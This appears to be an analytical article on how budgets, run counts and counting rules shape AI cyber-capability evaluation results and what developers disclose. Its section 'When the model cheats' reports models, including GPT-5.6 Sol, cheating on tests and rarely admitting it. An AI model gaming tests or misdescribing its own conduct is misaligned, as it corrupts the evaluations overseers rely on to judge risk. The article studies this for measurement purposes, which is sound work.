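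Some coverage led with the time of the fastest run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains that this was the fastest run, at 5 hours 18 minutes and about \$50. The median of the 12 runs was almost three times as long. An attacker could aim for the faster time by starting 12 runs at once and stopping them all at the first success, which would come to about \$600 at a similar hourly cost.

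A misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI kept the runs in its results and disclosed the fault. The results are good evidence of what the models can do from inside a network, but they don't measure how often the models would have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

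The Straits Times quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve them. But the floor applies to the test AISI ran. Its easier start could have made the success rate higher than it would have been on the test AISI meant to run.

### When the model cheats

METR tests a model on tasks of many lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the length at which the model's success rate falls to a stated level, such as 50%. This length is the model's time horizon. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

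METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. To see why this matters so much, suppose a model makes ten runs on tasks that take a human about 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails honestly in three. The table shows the model's success rate under each rule for counting cheating runs, next to METR's 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, as R&D World reports it.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon |
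|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10, or 40% | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 4 of 7, or 57% | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% | over 270 hours |

In the invented example, the 50% time horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two. How far above depends on results from even longer tasks, and METR has few of those. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Reclassifying a few runs on such tasks can change the estimate a lot.

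Discarding the cheating runs removed the data for several of the long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes these as some of METR's most informative tasks. The 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

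None of the rules measures how often the model would have succeeded if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would never have succeeded honestly on those runs, and counting it as success assumes it always would have, so the honest success rate in the invented example lies between 40% and 70%. Discarding those runs gives a good estimate only if the model would have succeeded as often on them as on the rest. If it mostly cheats when it's stuck, the 57% from discarding is too high.

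METR's usual rule is a reasonable way to avoid rewarding cheating. But for a rule-out claim, it has the same weakness as a tight token limit, because it counts an unknown outcome as a failure. An evaluator testing whether a model lacks a skill would do better to close the loophole and run the task again.

Counting cheating runs as successes instead of failures usually changes a plain success rate less than a time horizon. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the share of runs with detected cheating in AISI's cyber tests, which ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 12.6%, so counting all of those runs as successes would raise its score by at most 12.6 percentage points, and by less if some of the cheating hadn't produced a flag. In METR's test, the same change multiplied the time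 horizon by about 24.

All of these rules also depend on detecting cheating, because a successful cheat that nobody detects counts as an honest success under every one of them. AISI used a language model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds, because that model may have missed some cases. Asking the tested models was not a reliable alternative, since they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

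### Timeouts, refusals and the decision to stop

Evaluators rerun after some timeouts but not others. McFadyen and colleagues reran any run in which a single call to the model took longer than 90 minutes. Even at a slow 10 tokens per second, 16,000 tokens of reasoning would take less than half an hour, so a 90-minute call had probably hung. They didn't rerun tool calls that hit the 180-second limit. The agent received an error message instead, because the limit was part of the test and rerunning those calls would have given the agent extra attempts.

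Reruns can inflate a score if the evaluator is more willing to blame the infrastructure when a run fails. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time and the evaluator reruns half of its failures once. The reported pass@1 would be about 40%. Evaluators can prevent this by deciding what counts as a fault before seeing the results, and by rerunning affected successes as well as failures.

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. If a model refuses half of its runs and succeeds in 60% of the rest, it scores 30% with refusals counted as failures and 60% with them excluded. The 30% is the success rate for someone who asks once, while the 60% is a better estimate of the model's ability. An attacker who can rephrase the request or ask again may get close to the higher figure.

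The 60% could still be wrong if the model refuses the hardest or most dangerous tasks most often, because the remaining runs would come mainly from easier tasks. Testing a version that doesn't refuse avoids this problem. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards disabled, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final version.

Evaluators also exclude whole tasks. Wei and colleagues removed 10 unsolvable tasks from a set of 100, and McFadyen and colleagues used the 86 of TerminalBench's 89 tasks whose scoring software worked reliably. Both had good reasons, but excluding tasks changes the score. A model that solves 58% of 90 usable tasks would get 52% on all 100. Removing a task because no model has solved it would be much harder to defend, since it may be the kind of task that a more capable model would solve first.

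The number of runs can depend on the results. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of money when one run costs hundreds of dollars, but a poorly chosen stopping rule could stop too early. After five failures in five runs, for example, the usual standard error formula gives zero, even though a model that succeeds 30% of the time would produce that result about one time in six.

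Stopping at the first success causes a larger error in the other direction. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of runs, and the evaluator stops after the first success or ten failures. Dividing successes by runs would give an average score of about 24%. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the model can ever do the task has a good reason to stop there, but shouldn't report the resulting fraction as pass@1.

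## Comparing models and tracking trends when settings differ

Anthropic's ExploitBench results for Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5 can't be compared, because one is a share of vulnerabilities and the other is a share of runs. ExploitBench is a public test built from 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced a full exploit at least once for 21 of the 41 (51%). For Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists 132 full exploits in 410 runs (32%). The lower percentage therefore doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

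The tasks also have to match. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks in which agents must turn a known flaw in real software into a working exploit, while Anthropic uses a version with 869 tasks. Evaluators can run each task with the target's standard defences on or off, and Wang and colleagues found that success rates drop substantially with them on. Sometimes two models are tested on different problems, and Anthropic warns that one set of its curves is not "a head-to-head on shared bugs". AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so an unlucky choice of tasks could reverse a ranking.

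Smaller details of the setup can also change a score. ExploitBench's software stops a run after 5 hours. Anthropic raised this to 12 hours so that runs at high reasoning effort would still be limited by the 300-turn cap rather than by time. Anthropic also ran every task in a variant where the software prompts an agent that stops early to keep trying, which raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 milestones. On ExploitGym, Anthropic has the model under test judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so differences between models' scores partly reflect differences in how they judge.

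An evaluator who runs every model in-house can match most of these settings. AISI did this when it compared open and closed models on 70 of its cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. But nobody can match every kind of limit at once, because models differ in price and speed.

### Equal time, equal money and equal tokens

Wang and colleagues gave every model two hours per task. The last column of the table is the average cost per task multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of tasks solved, a figure that isn't from their paper. Mythos Preview solved the most tasks, 157, but is missing from the table because the paper gives no cost for it.

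| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Cost per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 120 | 69.8 | \$34.55 | \$259 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 54 | 103.5 | \$25.43 | \$423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 66.7 | \$21.76 | \$1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | 75.6 | \$9.02 | \$675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | 14.4 | \$3.40 | \$436 |
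| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | 118.0 | \$6.39 | \$1,435 |

Given equal time, Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks and Opus 4.7 solved 7. But Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average and cost about \$3,050 for the whole benchmark. For that money, Opus 4.6 could have tried about 140 tasks and solved two or three of them, so Opus 4.7 leads when spending is equal. The counts are small, so neither lead is certain.

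The two-hour limit didn't affect all models equally either. GLM-5.1 averaged 118 minutes out of 120, so nearly all of its runs must have hit the limit. It made about two calls per minute and GPT-5.5 made more than five, so two hours is enough for roughly 250 calls by GLM-5.1 and 650 by GPT-5.5. Slow servers could explain part of that difference, and if so, GLM-5.1 might have scored higher on faster hardware. The scaffolds differed too, and GLM-5.1 ran in one that Anthropic built for its own models. The table therefore ranks combinations of a model, a scaffold and a server.

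Equal tokens can give yet another ranking. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated attacks and found that performance rose in line with the logarithm of the compute used, with no plateau. If each doubling of tokens adds $b$ points to a model's score, and its tokens cost $1/r$ as much as a rival's, then moving from equal tokens to equal dollars raises its score relative to the rival's by

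$$b\log_2 r.$$

Suppose that with 10 million tokens each, model A scores 40% and model B scores 32%, and that both gain 5 points each time their token budget doubles. B's tokens cost a quarter as much, but it produces them at half the speed. With equal tokens, A leads by 8 points. For the price of A's 10 million tokens, B gets 40 million and scores 42%, so B leads by 2. In the time A takes to use 10 million tokens, B uses 5 million and scores 27%, so A leads by 13.

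Which comparison matters depends on the attacker. A criminal group that pays for access has a budget in dollars, while an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before a company patches it is short of time. Tokens are the easiest limit for an evaluator to fix, but no attacker has a budget in tokens as such, and tokens aren't quite a common unit because developers split text into them in different ways.

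Models may also use the same token budget differently. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from CoBench, an internal test in which a model diagnoses engineering problems that staff had already solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic says one possible reason is that Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations for the same token budget.

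### Time horizons at two budgets

To estimate a model's time horizon, an evaluator fits a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks take humans longer. A common form is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then $h_{50}\times 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, it's a quarter of the 50% horizon, so readers shouldn't compare an 80% horizon from one evaluator with a 50% horizon from another.

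AISI uses 80% horizons for its narrow cyber tasks. It fitted them at several token budgets, counting a run as a success only if the agent succeeded within that budget. When the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

These increases are large, but they would be larger if tokens were the only obstacle. Under AISI's power law relating a task's length to the tokens it needs, 20 times the tokens should be enough for tasks 20 to 70 times as long. The horizons grew only six- or sevenfold, so the agents must also have failed on long tasks for other reasons.

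The 14-hour estimate is also less certain than the 2-hour one. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI also said in May that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate horizons. Its July estimates use a penalised fit, which can keep the estimate finite when a model solves nearly every task, but the size of the penalty then partly determines the estimate.

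### How the budget changes the trend

AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the frontier trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The slope changes because the larger budget increases newer models' horizons by a larger factor. If it multiplied every model's horizon by the same amount, the whole line would move up on a logarithmic scale and its slope would stay the same.

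Suppose the frontier horizon at 2.5 million tokens had risen from 20 minutes to 2 hours in a year, which is about 2.6 doublings. A trend 60% steeper would have about 4.1 doublings in the same year, so if it ended at 14 hours, it must have started at about 48 minutes. The extra tokens would then have multiplied the older model's horizon by 2.4 and the newer model's by 7.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Making that trend 60% steeper would cut the doubling time to about 2.9 months. This is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different periods, but the change would be larger than from leaving out any single model, which AISI found gives estimates of 4.1 to 5.0 months.

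The choice matters a lot for planning. Suppose a government wants to know when models will manage a 40-hour task 80% of the time. If the task length they can manage starts at 2 hours and doubles every 4.7 months, that would take about 20 months, but if it starts at 14 hours and doubles every 2.9 months, it would take four to five months. AISI stresses that its fitted curve is not a prediction, and a trend based on a handful of models could easily change. Still, an official who saw only the trend at 2.5 million tokens would probably expect to have far more time than is safe to assume.

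Two trends can also differ when budgets are nearly equal. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study in which Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models and ten professional security experts. With 2 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

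Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months is longer than AISI's 4.7, but the studies used different tasks, human baselines, success rates and start dates, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong. The success rate may matter least for the trend, because in November 2025 AISI got the same doubling time, 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. AISI's estimate also fell from 8 months in November to 4.7 in February with its own method, a larger difference than the one between AISI and Lyptus.

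### Keeping an old limit for comparability

AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit so that new results could be compared with older ones, which used the same limit. A new model tested with 50 million tokens would look better than an old one partly because it had 20 times the budget. The limit also lowers success rates enough to keep horizons measurable. AISI accepts that the resulting figures understate what frontier models can do, and its simple scaffold lowers them further.

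The benefit of the token limit is shrinking. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six. With so few failures on long tasks, AISI couldn't tell how quickly success would fall on even longer ones, and the upper error bars became very wide. For these two models, longer tasks would now improve the measurement more than a tighter token limit would.

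An equal limit also understates the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones. The comparison is fair in that both have the same resources, but it makes progress look slower than it would at the budgets a serious attacker might use.

A success curve from large-budget runs avoids most of this trade-off, because it gives a score at 2.5 million tokens for comparison with older models and another at 50 million for assessing risk. Older models tested with only 2.5 million tokens would need new runs to get a score at 50 million, and their developers may have withdrawn them by then.

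### Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at two hours and six

Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on ExploitGym with limits of 2 and 6 hours of clock time. Its text describes only the 2-hour results, where Opus 5 was "approaching Mythos 5". In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card, thezvi describes Opus 5 as strong at 2 hours but falling behind at 6. The claim that the gap widens is therefore his reading of Anthropic's chart. He also applies it to ExploitBench, but Anthropic's main limit there was 300 turns, and it didn't compare two time limits.

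If he is right about ExploitGym, an evaluator would have found the models close with a 2-hour limit on each run, but Mythos 5 clearly ahead with a 6-hour limit. Other results in the card suggest why extra hours might help Mythos 5 more. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, a model has to find a flaw in open-source software and then exploit it. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 reached the top score on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. On a test with known crashes in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 52.4% of runs and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. A model that finds the flaw but then gets stuck on the exploit would gain less from another four hours.

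AISI reached a different conclusion with its cyber ranges, where it gave each attempt 100 million tokens and judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview to be similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks. The tests probably measure different skills. AISI built weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords into its ranges, so an agent may depend less on writing difficult new exploits. AISI also tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5. A larger budget therefore doesn't necessarily widen the gap between two models, and evaluators have to check this for each kind of task.

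### How much ten runs can show

Mythos Preview's two checkpoints succeeded in 3 and 6 of their ten runs each on The Last Ones, a difference with a p-value of 0.37. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the checkpoint makes no difference and that 9 of the 20 runs would have succeeded regardless. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9, and 62,120 of them, or 37%, split the successes between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. These counts alone therefore don't establish that the later checkpoint is better.

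These results don't rule out an improvement either. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AISI has other evidence of improvement, since the later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. That evidence is also weak on its own, because even if the earlier checkpoint had failed ten out of ten attempts, the p-value would be 0.21.

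Opus 5 later solved The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. Comparing this result with Mythos Preview's gives a p-value of 0.07 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.63 for the later one. The counts are consistent with AISI's judgement that the models performed comparably, but with ten runs each, a real difference could easily go undetected.

The average number of steps gives more information when there are few runs, because a run that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. In its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI measured an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The steps aren't equally hard, though, so a gain of six near the end of the attack may mean more than a gain of six at the start.

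The average and the best run can also rank models differently. On Doing Life, a 23-step range with some basic defences, Opus 5's best run reached step 22, one further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Because the best runs were only one step apart, the average is probably the better guide to which model is more capable.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

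UK AISI / CAISI (2026), published in July, is a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both institutes are independent of the developers, so they could compare models from different companies under their own rules.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, which the institutes call the standard limit. It succeeded once, while the most capable closed models had succeeded 6 and 7 times out of 10. Tested separately, these differences have p-values of 0.06 and 0.02, respectively. Kimi K3 also trailed the leading US models in average progress, reaching step 17 compared with their 28.5. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, reached step 11 on average.

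The gap on ExploitBench is much harder to attribute to chance. Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit in 41 samples, while the leading US models achieved one in 20 of 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading US models. All the models were tested on the same 41 vulnerabilities, but the institutes don't state the number of attempts or the token limit for this test. If the limits differed, they could have affected the size of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

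The institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off, and found that Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain Kimi K3's lower scores, so the comparison is a reasonable test of what the models can do. It doesn't show what the public can get from them, because ordinary customers use the US models with safeguards on.

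The assessment also compares models that took different tests. The institutes put every model on a single scale of cyber ability. Their method is based on item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solved. On this scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance.

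The method can fill gaps in the data, but it assumes that one number describes a model's cyber ability reasonably well. Kimi K3's position comes from ExploitBench alone because its hosting setup limited which tests the institutes could run. The other models' positions come from more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. Kimi K3's wider error bar reflects the smaller number of tasks, but probably not the chance that it's unusually weak at exploits and better at other cyber work. Different token limits would cause a similar problem, since a tight limit on one benchmark could make its tasks look harder or the model look weaker.

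### What this means for thresholds

A threshold such as "succeeds in 20% of runs" is incomplete without a token budget. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If its success rate rises by the same amount each time the budget doubles, it crosses 20% at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would report the model as below the threshold, and one with a limit of 20 million would report it as above.

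Wei and colleagues argue that risk assessments should consider what an attacker can do within a fixed compute budget. For example, a threshold might be a 20% success rate for an attacker who spends \$100 per attempt. The evaluator would have to justify the \$100, but two evaluators who used this threshold would be testing the same claim.

A threshold in dollars also needs updating after release. Suppose \$100 buys 7 million tokens from the hypothetical model, enough for a success rate of about 15%. If the price halves, the same money buys 14 million tokens and the model crosses the threshold, although nobody has changed the model. A threshold in tokens would not reflect the price change.

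Developers also compare models to decide whether a new one has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 hadn't reached its threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons partly because Mythos 5, which it considers stronger in that area, hadn't reached it either. This reasoning is sound if Mythos 5's result was right and the ranking holds at the budgets an attacker could use. A ranking from short runs isn't enough, because the weaker model may overtake the stronger one at a higher limit. In the ExploitGym example, the extra time appears to help Mythos 5 more, so the longer runs would support the assumption that Opus 5 is weaker. If they had helped Opus 5 more, a 2-hour test would have given false reassurance.

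To reduce this risk, AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. AISI is also developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. An evaluator could use such a forecast as a warning that a model may cross a threshold, but it would be weaker evidence that the model will stay below it, since newer models have tended to gain more from extra tokens than older ones did.

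## What developers' and evaluators' reports disclose

To apply a threshold such as "20% of runs at \$100 per attempt", a reader needs to know how many runs the model had and the limit at which the evaluator stopped each one. Some prominent cyber results from 2026 include both numbers, while others include little beyond a percentage. The same organisation may disclose the settings for one test and omit them for another.

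### Attempt counts in July 2025

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what seven developers disclosed about their dangerous capability tests. Anthropic and OpenAI described the tools and repeated attempts used to obtain several cyber results. For capture-the-flag tasks, Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI reported pass@12. The Institute marked Google DeepMind and Meta as "None mentioned", and xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as "No tests reported".

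The two capture-the-flag scores weren't comparable, because one was pass@12 and the other was pass@30. A model with a 5% chance of success on each run of every task would score 46% on the first measure and 79% on the second. Both developers labelled their scores, so readers could at least see the mismatch.

OpenAI also used different rules in different domains. It often reported pass@1 for self-improvement (a model's ability to do AI research) and a majority vote among 32 answers for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. A model could get full credit on a cyber task by succeeding once in twelve attempts, but it had only one attempt at many AI research tasks. This difference is hard to justify as realistic, since an AI researcher can usually rerun a failed experiment and keep the version that works.

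The Institute's finding of "None mentioned" may be too harsh on Google. Google's May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reported using 50 trials for its situational awareness tests and gave a recalculated RE-Bench score based on the best of several runs. The Institute either assessed a different document or didn't count these as disclosures about repeated attempts.

The Institute also checked which version of the model each developer had tested. Anthropic and OpenAI both used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety training and so rarely refuses. Neither reported training the model further on tasks like those in the test, a step that Goemans and colleagues want elicitation to include in the most demanding cases.

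The entries for Google and Meta are well over a year old, and both companies have published newer cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns developers' disclosures into trading cards, includes Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. The 2025 comparison is a baseline for these companies and may not describe their current practice.

### Four basic settings in 2026

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests the firm ran with OpenAI on three sets of cyber tasks. The table compares Irregular's disclosures with those of Anthropic, AISI and CAISI. "Not found" means the evaluator's published account gives no value, though a linked paper or a confidential report to the developer might.

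| Result | Tasks | Runs | Counting rule | Limit on each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ExploitBench, in the Opus 5 card | Stated: 41 | Stated: 410 in total | Stated: share of runs with a full exploit | Stated: 300 turns, 12 hours |
| AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | Stated: one 32-step attack | Stated: 10 | Stated: completed attacks and average steps | Stated: 100 million tokens |
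| AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 on ExploitBench | Stated: 41 | Partly stated: 41 samples, attempts not given | Stated: full exploits | Not found |
| Irregular: FrontierCyber | Partly stated: 226, with no count for each difficulty level | Not found | Partly stated: "solving" | Not found |
| Irregular: CyScenarioBench | Stated: 10 | Not found | Stated: "average success rate" | Not found |
| Irregular: Atomic Challenges | Stated: 22 | Not found | Stated: "at least once", plus averages | Not found |

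The first two rows contain more detail than the Future of Life Institute found for anyone in July 2025, when the best entries had a value of *k* and a description of the tools. But Irregular doesn't report a value of *k*, so practice hasn't improved everywhere.

Better disclosure doesn't always come with more runs. Anthropic's 410 runs amount to ten per vulnerability, compared with the 30 attempts behind its 2025 capture-the-flag scores. The tests differ, so Anthropic hasn't necessarily cut back, but the number of attempts matters for tasks the model never solves. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the success rate is 9.5% after 30 straight failures and 26% after ten.

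Reports give less detail about sampling settings than about run counts. Anthropic reported using the default settings for its Mythos Preview benchmark tests. Irregular's report has a section headed "Testing Configuration", but it describes only the three sets of tasks. The firm does not disclose the temperature, reasoning effort, scaffold, submission rule, excluded runs or confidence intervals.

### A large gain with no stated budget

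FrontierCyber's challenges use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). If each model had one run per challenge, the difference would be more than five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

A difference in the number of attempts could produce a gap that size, though. A model with a 15% chance of solving each challenge per attempt would solve 39% of them at least once in three attempts. Irregular says it used the same snapshot of the benchmark for both models, which rules out a change in the tasks but not a difference in the number of attempts.

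Extra attempts are unlikely to explain Astra's higher score. It would be odd for Irregular to have given Astra more attempts than Sol, and the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, also rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Extra runs don't raise an average on their own, so Astra is almost certainly better than Sol. But readers can't judge how much Astra would help an attacker, because the 38% could come from one cheap run per challenge or from many expensive ones.

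Irregular does not state how many runs it made on CyScenarioBench, but a reader can estimate the minimum from the 59% average. Irregular probably made at least seven runs on each of the ten scenarios, assuming that every scenario had the same number of runs and that each run either passed or failed. Seven is the smallest number that can give an average that rounds to 59% (41 of 70, or 58.6%). With six runs per scenario, the closest averages are 35 of 60 (58.3%) and 36 of 60 (60%).

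Irregular also groups the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did best of all on Hard. The labels therefore poorly predict how difficult a challenge is for these models, at least below the Elite level.

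Irregular doesn't say how many Elite challenges there were, which makes it hard to base a rule-out claim on the zeros in that group. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, there were at most 31. Sol's highest rate in any group was 17%, or at most 17.5% before rounding. To solve 34 challenges at that rate, it needed at least 195 outside the Elite group, which leaves no more than 31 inside it. If Astra had one run at each of 31 challenges and failed them all, its average success rate on challenges of that kind could still be as high as 9%. With fewer challenges, this upper bound would be higher.

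Irregular limits its conclusion to the capabilities "we observed", which it says didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This leaves open what a larger budget might achieve.

On the Atomic Challenges, Astra solved 20 of 22 tasks at least once and averaged 100% in two of the three domains. The two tasks it never solved must therefore be in the third, evasion, where it averaged 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular calls this "essentially unchanged", but whether that is right depends on the number of runs. If each model had 50 evasion runs, the difference would have a standard error of about 10 points, so a sizeable gain or loss could easily look like no change.

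The report also says that Astra's successful runs were "substantially less expensive" than Sol's, but gives no figure. It assumes the same price per token for both, so the claim is that Astra used fewer tokens. The comparison leaves out failed runs, which count towards the cost per success. Astra's higher success rate probably makes it cheaper on that measure too, but readers can't calculate by how much.

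Irregular reported a limit of 1,000 turns and its average costs per run in its March 2026 study with AISI.

### What a score of 100% could mean

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page introducing the model, reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench. The sentence with this figure doesn't give the number of runs or explain how results were counted, and other evaluators have scored the same 41 vulnerabilities in at least three ways.

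Anthropic counted a vulnerability as solved for Mythos Preview if at least one run produced a full exploit, so a model with ten runs per vulnerability could score 100% while failing nine runs out of ten. For Mythos 5, it reported the share of runs that succeeded, so 100% would mean that the model never failed. A third method gives credit for partial progress. A score of 100% would also mean that every run fully succeeded, but lower scores are easy to misread. For example, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% without ever producing a full exploit.

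Astra performs very well on this test under any of these rules. But a model that succeeds on every vulnerability at least once is quite a different tool for an attacker from one that succeeds in every run, particularly if the attacker gets only one attempt. OpenAI may define the score elsewhere, but it could have added the rule to the original sentence in a few words.

### Conditions beyond the model's settings

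AISI gives a much fuller account of the conditions in Zero Energy, the hardened network that two OpenAI models took over in every completed run. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states the most important condition in its abstract, which is that the models' cyber safeguards were off, and adds that the results don't reflect performance with them on.

Several other conditions made the attack easier. Help Net Security reports that the network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. AISI turned off some built-in Windows defences because they worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The router fault that gave the models extra access also made the attack easier.

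Other conditions may have limited the models' performance. They had no internet access, according to Mathur, and no human to guide them. AISI gave them an objective with no further instructions.

The effect of the network's design is harder to judge. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Those features give attackers more places to get in, but they also make a real network more complicated to take over.

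Readers can't use all this to calculate a corrected success rate, but they can see which claims the test supports. The test is strong evidence that the models can take over this kind of network from the inside when nobody responds to the attack. It isn't evidence that they could get past a capable security team, as Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out when AISI published the results.

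In covering the test, Mathur gives the number of runs for both models that succeeded, but says only that GPT-5.6 Sol "did not complete the test in any attempt". If Sol had three attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence); if it had twelve, the upper bound would be 22%. The run count matters more for Sol than for the other two because a few failures are only weak evidence that a model can't complete the test, whereas a single success shows that it can.

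### Conclusions given in words

The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model "meets or exceeds" the performance of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all the cyber tests in the card. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 had said that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test.

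The two summaries rank the models but don't say how far apart their scores are. "Meets or exceeds" could describe a tie or a doubling of the success rate. Scores and settings belong in the body of a card, and Anthropic does publish them there, as with the ExploitBench limits for Opus 5. But many readers will read only the summary, and adding one or two scores with their run counts would take little space.

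A developer sometimes needs only a ranking, for example to decide that a new model should have at least the safeguards of a weaker one. A ranking isn't enough to support the other cyber conclusion in the Opus 5.5 summary, that Anthropic sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". This is a mild rule-out claim, and its strength depends on how hard Anthropic looked, including how many runs it made and how long it let them continue.

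Anthropic bases its conclusion about AI research on a different kind of evidence. It says that Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace its research staff, and that internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Measures of pace don't come from repeated runs of a task, so knowing the temperature and token limits would do little to help readers interpret them. Readers would need to know what Anthropic counts as progress, over what period, and how it separates AI's contribution from that of extra staff or computing power.

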